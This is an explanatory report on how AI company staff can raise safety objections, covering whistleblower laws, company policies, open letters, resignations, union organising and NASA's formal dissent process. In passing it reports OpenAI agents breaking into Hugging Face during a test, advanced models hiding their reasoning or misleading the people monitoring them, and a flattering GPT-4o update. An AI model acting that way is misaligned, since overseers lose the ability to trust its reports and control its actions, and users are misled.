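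*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but finds weaknesses in the drafting. The most serious is that a report of danger would be protected only if the company had also failed "to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and the bill does not define it. A company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or an extra filter, and argue that the employee had no protection. The back pay rule also does not mention equity, and courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, which may be a large part of a senior engineer's pay.

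The bill would give limited protection to the three people who reported the skipped test. It would cover the two engineers, but the company broke a California law and the bill counts only breaches of federal law, so they would have to show that the missing test created a substantial danger and that the company had not responded properly. The bill would still not cover the contractor, because his contract is with the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues want to extend it to anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and to breaches of state laws on AI.

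The bill has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to fast-track the original bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on November 5.

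Federal action could also remove protections. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups warned against federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. If Congress passed Grassley's bill with broad pre-emption, an engineer in California could gain the right to report less severe dangers but lose the right to report breaches of a safety framework.

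### The European position

The EU Whistleblower Directive has applied explicitly to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects a much wider group than any of the American laws. OpenAI's policy lists contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, job applicants, shareholders and people who help someone else report, among others. A contractor at an outside evaluator would have a good claim if European law governed the work.

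Europeans can also go public if an authority has failed to act on their report in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool in November 2025 through which people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law probably would not protect her job. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects only people who report breaches of EU law, though these include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. It would protect reports about some risky but lawful decisions, but only on subjects the AI Act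 covers.

### The case for narrow protection

There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure. A report about a dangerous model may contain the model's design, or the prompts that make it explain how to grow a pathogen. OpenAI (2026) says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and that its confidentiality agreements prohibit the latter except in legally protected disclosures. It also cites the importance of its technology to US national security.

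People who report concerns can also be mistaken. A product engineer who cannot find a test in the release file may not know that another team ran it under a different name. Investigating his report would take time from the specialists who should be testing the next model. LawAI sees it as an advantage that the employees SB 53 covers are likely to be those best placed to judge the risks. A very broad law might also lead companies to show sensitive results to fewer people, leaving fewer who could spot a mistake.

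Concern about secrecy is a better argument for limiting who may receive a report than for limiting who may make one. Under SB 53, outside reports already go to public authorities and are exempt from California's public records law. Before sharing a report with other agencies, the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. These precautions would work just as well for a contractor's report. The reasonable cause requirement also deals with many careless accusations. The argument about expertise is stronger for reports of danger, which call for judgement, than for reports that a company skipped a test it had promised.

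### How the companies' own policies compare

AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, has made the most detailed comparison of those policies. Koch, who wrote about Congress's proposals with two co-authors, is also one of AIWI's leaders, so the two sources are not independent. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only one of six major developers to have published a full policy. Anthropic had published the part that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The other four were Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to commit publicly to monitoring how well its whistleblowing system works, but no company had published regular figures on how many reports it receives and what happens to the people who make them.

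AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, for example by separating safety concerns from misconduct and promising an update on reports of misconduct within thirty days. It also appeared to open its anonymous channel to all staff, which goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But the policy did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that the law requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. The policy also did not explain how to appeal. AIWI warns that company policies do not usually give employees rights they can enforce in court.

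AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme, in which 75% of people in successful cases had first reported internally, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, those who went to their employer first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others:

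(95/75) / (5/25) ≈ 6.3.

The figures come from different groups, so the real ratio could be quite different. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because a company cannot punish someone for a report it has not heard about. Telling a manager may still be the only way for an engineer to stop a release planned for next week.

### Use of the laws so far

No retaliation suit under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is not about its treatment of employees, and the three dismissed researchers do not appear to have sued. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and staff may have used it without outsiders knowing, because reports to the attorney general are confidential.

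From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report should give outsiders a first idea of whether engineers use the law. A low number of disclosures would be hard to interpret, because companies might be fixing problems internally or staff might be afraid to report them.

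## Open letters, resignations and attempts to organise

Whistleblower laws and company policies mostly help one person report one problem through an approved channel. Some engineers who distrust those channels, or who object to something no rule forbids, have published open letters, resigned publicly, talked to reporters and begun to discuss forming unions.

### The 2024 letter and its four principles

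In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements became public, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two worked or had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

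The signatories argued that governments did not yet oversee AI companies effectively, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that people have already earned.
- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
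- It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

No company appears to have accepted all four of the letter's demands in full, but several have accepted parts of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies' policies out of ten, and some of its criteria are close to those demands.

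| What the policy should contain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that contracts cannot block safety reports | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| An anonymous channel that allows replies | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Protection for reports to official AI safety bodies | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going public when other channels fail | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

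A company can write a good policy and still fail to follow it. Every company scored zero for measuring how well its system worked and for giving staff a right of appeal. OpenAI's score of ten for public disclosure is hard to reconcile with the policy it published two months later, which lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as possible misconduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

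The letter probably had some influence. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns four months later, and since January 2026 California has protected some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. But OpenAI had already released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements before the letter appeared, and it was also under pressure from reporters and a complaint to the SEC.

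### A letter that executives signed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress, in case the world ever needed them. Akrolsmir's copy of the launch-day list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

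The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of one, with a third party to check that every company complied.

Signing the statement was fairly safe, because many of the signatories' bosses signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight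 AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

This support made the statement more credible in Washington but less useful to staff for pressuring their employers, since it made no demands of the companies. The signatories' reason was that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted more and urged companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

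Critics also found the wording too soft. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reproduces a complaint by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that "emerging risks" could mean models escaping from a test or machines wiping out humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people with very different fears sign the same text.

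Even so, most staff did not sign. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Senior researchers were more likely to sign, and some people may never have seen the statement.

A letter can still help people who would act only if others did. Schulman thought this one established "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had used the same approach in a letter about limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their argument that the government's pressure would work only if staff at each company did not know where the others stood.

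### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long post on social media. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had joined the AI race because they trusted themselves more than their rivals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He objected to the race as a whole rather than to a particular release.

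Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones.

Coxon's colleagues were not surprised by what he wrote. One Anthropic employee told a staff group chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times. Six people told The New York Times that AI workers were now urging senior executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on the Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress.

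It is unclear how much Coxon contributed to this. His post turned a private conversation into a public one, and members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. But Amodei had already signed the July statement, Altman had said that month that development might have to slow down, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people at several companies. No report connects the resignation to a delayed model or a changed test. The companies had reasons to hesitate, including planned share listings and, according to two people who spoke to the Times, a fear that agreeing to slow down together would break antitrust law.

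### Leaving or staying

Someone who resigns gives up pay and influence, which makes their warning easier to believe. The company also loses their work, which matters to anyone who thinks the work itself is dangerous. But they can no longer run tests, comment on draft reports or see the next model. If worried people leave more often than others, the remaining staff will also become less cautious on average. Suppose eight people on a team of twenty would object to a risky launch. If five resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, the share who would object falls from 40% to 15%.

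About two days after Coxon left, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, made a case for staying. She encouraged people to consider "how to use your leverage in staying" and announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. The coalition's membership is not publicly known, and there is no publicly known case of it changing a decision.

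Employees can also object without resigning by talking to reporters. On November 24, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their newest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate described it to Mills. Some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. Researchers said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

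Some of the sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good answer to people who wanted to cancel releases but continue development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a ban on public release would not have stopped them.

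The report is strong evidence that the worry has spread beyond a few well-known critics, but it does not establish how common the worry is. The two companies have roughly 16,000 employees between them, by the LinkedIn estimate, and not all of Mills's sources necessarily worked there. The sources also did not identify a test that another engineer could check. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Speaking publicly would end the anonymity that had allowed them to talk.

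### Scott Alexander's case for a union

Also in November, the writer Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that employees who stay should organise. He thinks two colleagues acting together could be enough to gain some legal protection, without a traditional union that wins an election and negotiates a contract. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

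Alexander suggests such a group could demand better whistleblower protection, outside evaluators by a fixed date, or figures on how much computing power goes to safety. It could also make companies more careful about dismissals like those of the three OpenAI researchers in October. He thinks staff who trust their executives should organise too, because a promise is more believable if someone inside the company can make trouble when the company breaks it.

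Alexander's most ambitious idea is an agreement between staff at rival companies. Suppose OpenAI orders its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and may leave less written reasoning for people to monitor. The researchers refuse, and when Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first, they ask Anthropic's staff to refuse as well. If both groups keep refusing, neither company has to worry that the other will do so. Meta or a Chinese developer could still go ahead, but he hopes that governments would build on the agreement.

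Tech workers have changed what a company builds in the past. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias recalls that Google employees campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract. In May 2026 Google DeepMind staff in the UK decided to unionise, partly because they worried about military uses of their work. In the United States, only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union.

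### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private-sector employees, including highly paid professionals, whether or not they have a union. Section 7 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". According to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, this includes two or more employees acting together over pay or working conditions, and can include one employee who speaks for others or tries to get them to act. Alexander is therefore right that a small informal group can qualify.

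The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people with the authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, reward or assign work to other employees, among other powers, or to recommend such action effectively. Having one of these powers is enough if the person uses independent judgement, whatever their job title. A research lead who decides who works on which experiment may be a supervisor, while a senior engineer who directs only AI agents is not, because the agents are not employees. The Supreme Court also excludes managerial employees, who help set company policy. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might fall into this category, so the people with the most say over a release may have less protection than other staff if they join a strike.

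Legal protection also depends on the aim of a strike. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, some people reportedly worked 20-hour days. If the non-supervisors among them had walked out together over those hours, the Act would probably have protected them, even though the walkout might have delayed the launch. They would have had a much weaker claim to protection if they had walked out to make OpenAI cancel the launch because the model was dangerous to the public. The Supreme Court accepts that workers can seek better conditions by indirect means, but the link to their interests as employees can be too remote. Alexander considers the argument that human extinction would count as a deterioration in working conditions and concludes that it would probably fail.

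Employees can also lose protection because of how they protest. They generally cannot stay at work on pay and refuse only certain tasks, because the Board treats this as an unprotected partial strike. The researchers who refused to build the looped transformer but continued their other work would therefore be unprotected. Public criticism of a company's product can also lose protection if it is unconnected to a labour dispute. Labour law might therefore not protect an open letter that says only that a model is unsafe, though a whistleblower law might apply if an engineer reported the same information to an authority.

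A company cannot legally dismiss protected strikers for striking, but in an ordinary dispute over pay or conditions it can hire permanent replacements. The strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up, but that may not happen until after the launch they wanted to delay.

Agreements between unions also raise an antitrust question. Unions are generally exempt from antitrust law when they pursue their members' own interests and do not combine with employers. The exemption might not apply if two chief executives encouraged their staff to arrange a pause that the companies could not lawfully arrange themselves. Alexander acknowledges that his example may be on the edge of legality.

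### Do scarce skills give researchers power?

Alexander argues that a company could not easily replace dozens of top AI researchers and would therefore negotiate with them whether or not the law required it. The Google campaign against Project Maven gives his argument some support, since it concerned a product and worked without a strike.

The employees who worry most about a release may not be the ones the company needs to carry it out. OpenAI would have an immediate problem if the engineers who run ChatGPT's servers stopped work. If safety testers stopped, the company would lose evidence that might have delayed the launch, and could go ahead unless its rules made the tests compulsory and its leaders followed them. Other staff could also take over the testers' work. Only 3.3% of OpenAI's employees were willing to sign a mild statement that its own leaders supported, so it is hard to assume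 that many would join a strike against those leaders.

Owning shares can make engineers either less or more willing to act. An engineer with $4 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if a strike reduced their value by 5%, and she might also lose unvested shares if the company dismissed her. But someone who has already sold $1 million of shares can live without a salary for a long time. Anthropic's stock market listing may therefore make its staff more independent once they are free to sell, although they can also watch the share price fall each time someone criticises the company.

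Automation is likely to weaken their position eventually. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, but that figure does not measure how much the company still needs its engineers. If the remaining work includes decisions that every project needs, the people who make them each have more power than before, and a strike by them could stop everything. If AI agents can continue without them, a strike would disrupt the company much less. Alexander thinks automation could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027 and urges them to act while they still have leverage.

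### When OpenAI's staff did act together

The most successful collective action by AI company staff so far supported a chief executive. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 95% of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

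This supports Alexander's claim about bargaining power, because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. But the conditions were also favourable. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, so the threat to leave was believable and the signatories had little to lose by making it. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that Altman's removal had put in doubt. Researchers who strike against a release would have no comparable offer, unless they were willing to build similar models for a competitor.

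Employees could reasonably have signed the 2023 letter because they thought Altman's sudden, poorly explained dismissal was bad for the company and its mission. The board had not publicly accused him of a particular safety failure, so the letter was not simply a vote against caution. But more than twice as many OpenAI employees signed it as signed the 2026 statement on pacing, although the company was less than a tenth of its later size. OpenAI's board can still reverse a release decision, but a director who wants it to do so against the chief executive's wishes has to consider that the staff may side with the chief executive.

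## NASA, Boeing and Google's reliability engineers: three ways to handle objections

Engineers in older industries have also had to tell managers that something was not ready. After fatal accidents, NASA gave its staff a formal way to dispute decisions, and Congress changed the rules for Boeing employees who check aircraft for the US regulator. Google's reliability engineers avoid many arguments by agreeing in advance how much a service may fail before new releases stop. All three approaches could help engineers at AI companies, but they depend on conditions those companies often lack.

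### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructs the argument from testimony.

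Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. When a booster ignites, the pressure moves the joint's metal parts, and the first ring has to shift to close the gap. The engineers thought that if the first ring leaked during roughly the first 170 milliseconds, the second could probably still hold the gas. After that, the second ring might no longer be touching the metal. Cold makes rubber harder and slower to move, so it could delay the first seal until the second was no longer a reliable backup.

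The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past the first ring than on any other flight. In an 8:45 p.m. teleconference, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who managed the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

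NASA's managers disagreed. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't; he knew only that the launch would be "away from goodness" in the data they had. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones.

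Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their case, using photographs and a sketch, until they felt nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. He said the data were inconclusive, the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and the second would seal if the first did not. However, NASA had officially classified the joint since 1982 as having no backup.

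Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of the six joints held even on the day of the accident.

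The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. In her view, both organisations had come to treat O-ring damage as normal because shuttles had returned safely with it for years.

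Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the two highest officials in the launch chain, testified that they had not known Thiokol had objected. When NASA asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers there, who told him it was not his concern. Aldrich and Moore also did not know that Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches because of O-ring damage in July 1985, and had then waived it himself for six launches in a row.

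Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified but reinstated him under pressure from Congress, and he then led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly, whom some colleagues shunned, left the company.

### What the flights without damage showed

The argument about 53°F and 75°F went badly for the engineers partly because they compared only flights with damaged O-rings. A University of Waterloo teaching handout uses the case to show how people can misjudge a trend from part of the data. Among the seven flights with heat damage to the O-rings in these joints, temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, but one appears when the other sixteen flights are added.

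| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 23. The chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is

C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.4%,

or about one in 250. This overstates the evidence a little, because it draws the line at 65°F after looking at the results.

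In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a more careful analysis. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with another quantity, to relate O-ring damage to temperature, and then estimated how likely damage was to lead to a catastrophic joint failure. They put the risk of such a failure at 13% or more at 31°F, the launch temperature they used for Challenger. They estimated that waiting until 60°F would have reduced the risk to about 2%.

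These estimates are uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below anything in the data. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare their charts, and Boisjoly said he had been trying since October to get better measurements of how cold rubber behaves. But NASA also didn't usually ask for this kind of analysis. Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, said "Statistics don't count for anything," according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

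At a 13% risk, the launch would probably have succeeded, so nobody could have proved that it would fail, but nobody could have shown that it was safe either. The decision therefore depended largely on which side had to prove its case, and Thiokol practically conceded the launch by accepting that it had to prove danger. Anthropic's old rule put the burden on the side that wanted to proceed, because an inconclusive test counted against a model.

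### Columbia and the engineers outside the programme

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch, and engineers wanted photographs of the wing taken in orbit to see how bad the damage was. Managers did not pursue the requests. The wing failed on re-entry and all seven astronauts died. The accident investigation board found that engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe.

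NASA (2013) traces two of its later reforms to the board's report: technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), the board wanted an engineering authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first tried a system in which independent experts held warrants to approve technical decisions. It later replaced this system with a more integrated one, in which project managers, engineers and safety staff balance one another.

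Under the December 2024 version of NASA's rules for space flight projects, technical authorities are named individuals in engineering, safety or medicine. Their power comes from the agency's head, the Administrator, through a chain separate from the project. The project does not fund them, and managers at their NASA centre, not the project manager, sign their performance appraisals. They must formally agree to decisions that leave a safety risk. If the risk is to human safety, the people who would be in danger, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent.

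The separation is incomplete, because a project manager has to agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority. Ordinary engineers do not hold technical authority themselves, but they can take a problem to someone who does or raise a formal dissent. NASA gives a team member three choices about a decision: agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and dissent formally. The process then works as follows:

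1. The dissenter raises the issue, usually through a technical authority, who may first try to settle it informally.
2. If time allows, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their different positions, the likely consequences and what each recommends. In an emergency they can present it orally and write it up later.
3. The dispute goes to the next level of management, and the level above that also hears about it.
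4. Management records its decision, gives it to the dissenter and adds it to the project's files.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to successive levels of management, up to the Administrator.

A dissent at NASA does not automatically stop the work. When a technical authority and a project manager disagree, the manager can go ahead "at risk" while others settle the dispute, but must tell the next level of both the management and technical chains of command. If they disagree about the launch itself, the dispute could be settled too late to stop it.

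The rule about two levels would have mattered in 1986. Mulloy reported to Stanley Reinartz, who took part in the teleconference and decided not to take the matter higher. A formal dissent against Mulloy's position would have reached Aldrich, the next person in the chain, with a list of agreed facts that included the coldest flight and its soot. Boisjoly, who had just lost an argument with his own managers, would not have had to decide whether to interrupt a call with the customer. But he worked for a contractor, so the rule would have helped only if NASA had counted him as a member of the team.

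### Do NASA's engineers use the process?

NASA does not appear to publish regular figures on formal dissents, so the evidence is mainly individual cases and complaints. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, claims that earlier dissents led to changes. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group POGO, found few public examples of success. Successful dissents may attract little attention because the accidents they prevent never happen.

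Hyde and colleagues also describe what NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center calls "churn". Churn can be a technical argument that drags on although nobody has filed a formal dissent, or a threat to file one that delays a decision. The formal process helps managers by bringing the argument to an end. But a manager could also use the word "churn" to dismiss someone who has good reason to keep objecting.

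In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight, and several thrusters failed as it approached. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX vehicle after 286 days in orbit. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and published a 311-page investigation.

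According to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), one person told the investigators that if you did not support the desired outcome, "your input was filtered out or dismissed". Another said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that the investigators called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant". Administrator Jared Isaacman said that more than thirty launch attempts had caused schedule pressure and "decision fatigue", and that arguments over how to bring the crew home had become unprofessional.

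Some of these people stopped talking even though they had a formal right to dissent. A process that begins when someone objects cannot do much for people who have already decided that objecting is pointless. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* (Wattles, 2026) reports that NASA also let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself at first. Isaacman called that inconsistent with the agency's safety culture.

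Still, NASA was more cautious than in 1986. It was under heavy pressure to show that Starliner worked, but the capsule's condition was in doubt, so the agency chose the safer way home. The argument was bitter, but senior managers heard it. Boeing said it was grateful for the investigation, and NASASpaceFlight's *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026) reports that the company thought the findings would support changes already under way. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028.

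ExecutiveGov reports that under a reorganisation in May 2026, NASA's associate administrator also became its chief engineer, which merged two steps in the engineering chain of authority. An engineer's appeal therefore goes through one fewer senior person who might reject or support it. The projects' directorates now report straight to the Administrator, which may keep the chief engineer less involved in their schedules.

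A year earlier, more than 280 current and former employees had used the language of formal dissent in an open letter opposing cuts and other changes at the agency. *Flying* reports that the letter described a culture of fear and that the administration dismissed the complaints. The formal process deals with decisions inside a project, so it probably could not have settled a dispute over national policy.

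### Formal dissent at an AI company

An AI company could copy most of NASA's procedure with little extra work. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt off, while an experiment showed that users liked it. Under a rule like NASA's, the testers and the people who wanted to launch would have written one joint document. They could have agreed that users preferred the update and that no release test measured flattery. Someone two levels up would have known that the good result did not settle the testers' worry, and the testers would have received a written answer.

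A duty to reply to staff's objections would improve on the current arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where executives do not have to answer them. Executives would still make the decision. Boisjoly accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's objection and decide against it.

The top of NASA's appeal chain would be harder to copy. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive often makes or shares in the release decision, so there may not be two levels of management above the people deciding. The last appeal would have to go to the board or, at Anthropic, perhaps to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NASA's Administrator, by contrast, is a public official who answers to the president and Congress and has no ownership stake in the shuttle.

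NASA's process also favours dissenters who have data. Hyde and colleagues write that a dissenter should bring "a well-supported argument". The Challenger engineers had 24 earlier launches to learn from, and the boosters had changed relatively little between them. AI companies have short records, and a new model may behave quite differently from the last one. Requiring the same standard of evidence at these companies would exclude some of the most useful warnings. A company might therefore let a tester dissent because nobody has yet run the relevant test.

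A single week of testing, like the one OpenAI allowed for the original GPT-4o, also leaves little time for a joint document and two appeals. A company could solve this by going further than NASA's rules and guaranteeing that a formal dissent delays the release for a fixed period, say five working days, unless the board agrees to go ahead sooner.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that its design meets safety rules. The agency has never had enough specialists to check every part itself, so the law lets it delegate much of the work. At Boeing, some employees review drawings, test results and analyses, and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the aircraft complies. Boeing pays these employees, and they check their colleagues' designs.

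Delegation is practical because the people who know most about a new flight control system usually work for the company that built it, and a regulator would take years to duplicate their knowledge. The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers, who dealt with it directly. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorises an organisation within the company, and the company manages its members. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's organisation had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that supervised them had a little over forty staff.

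Crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not recover. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

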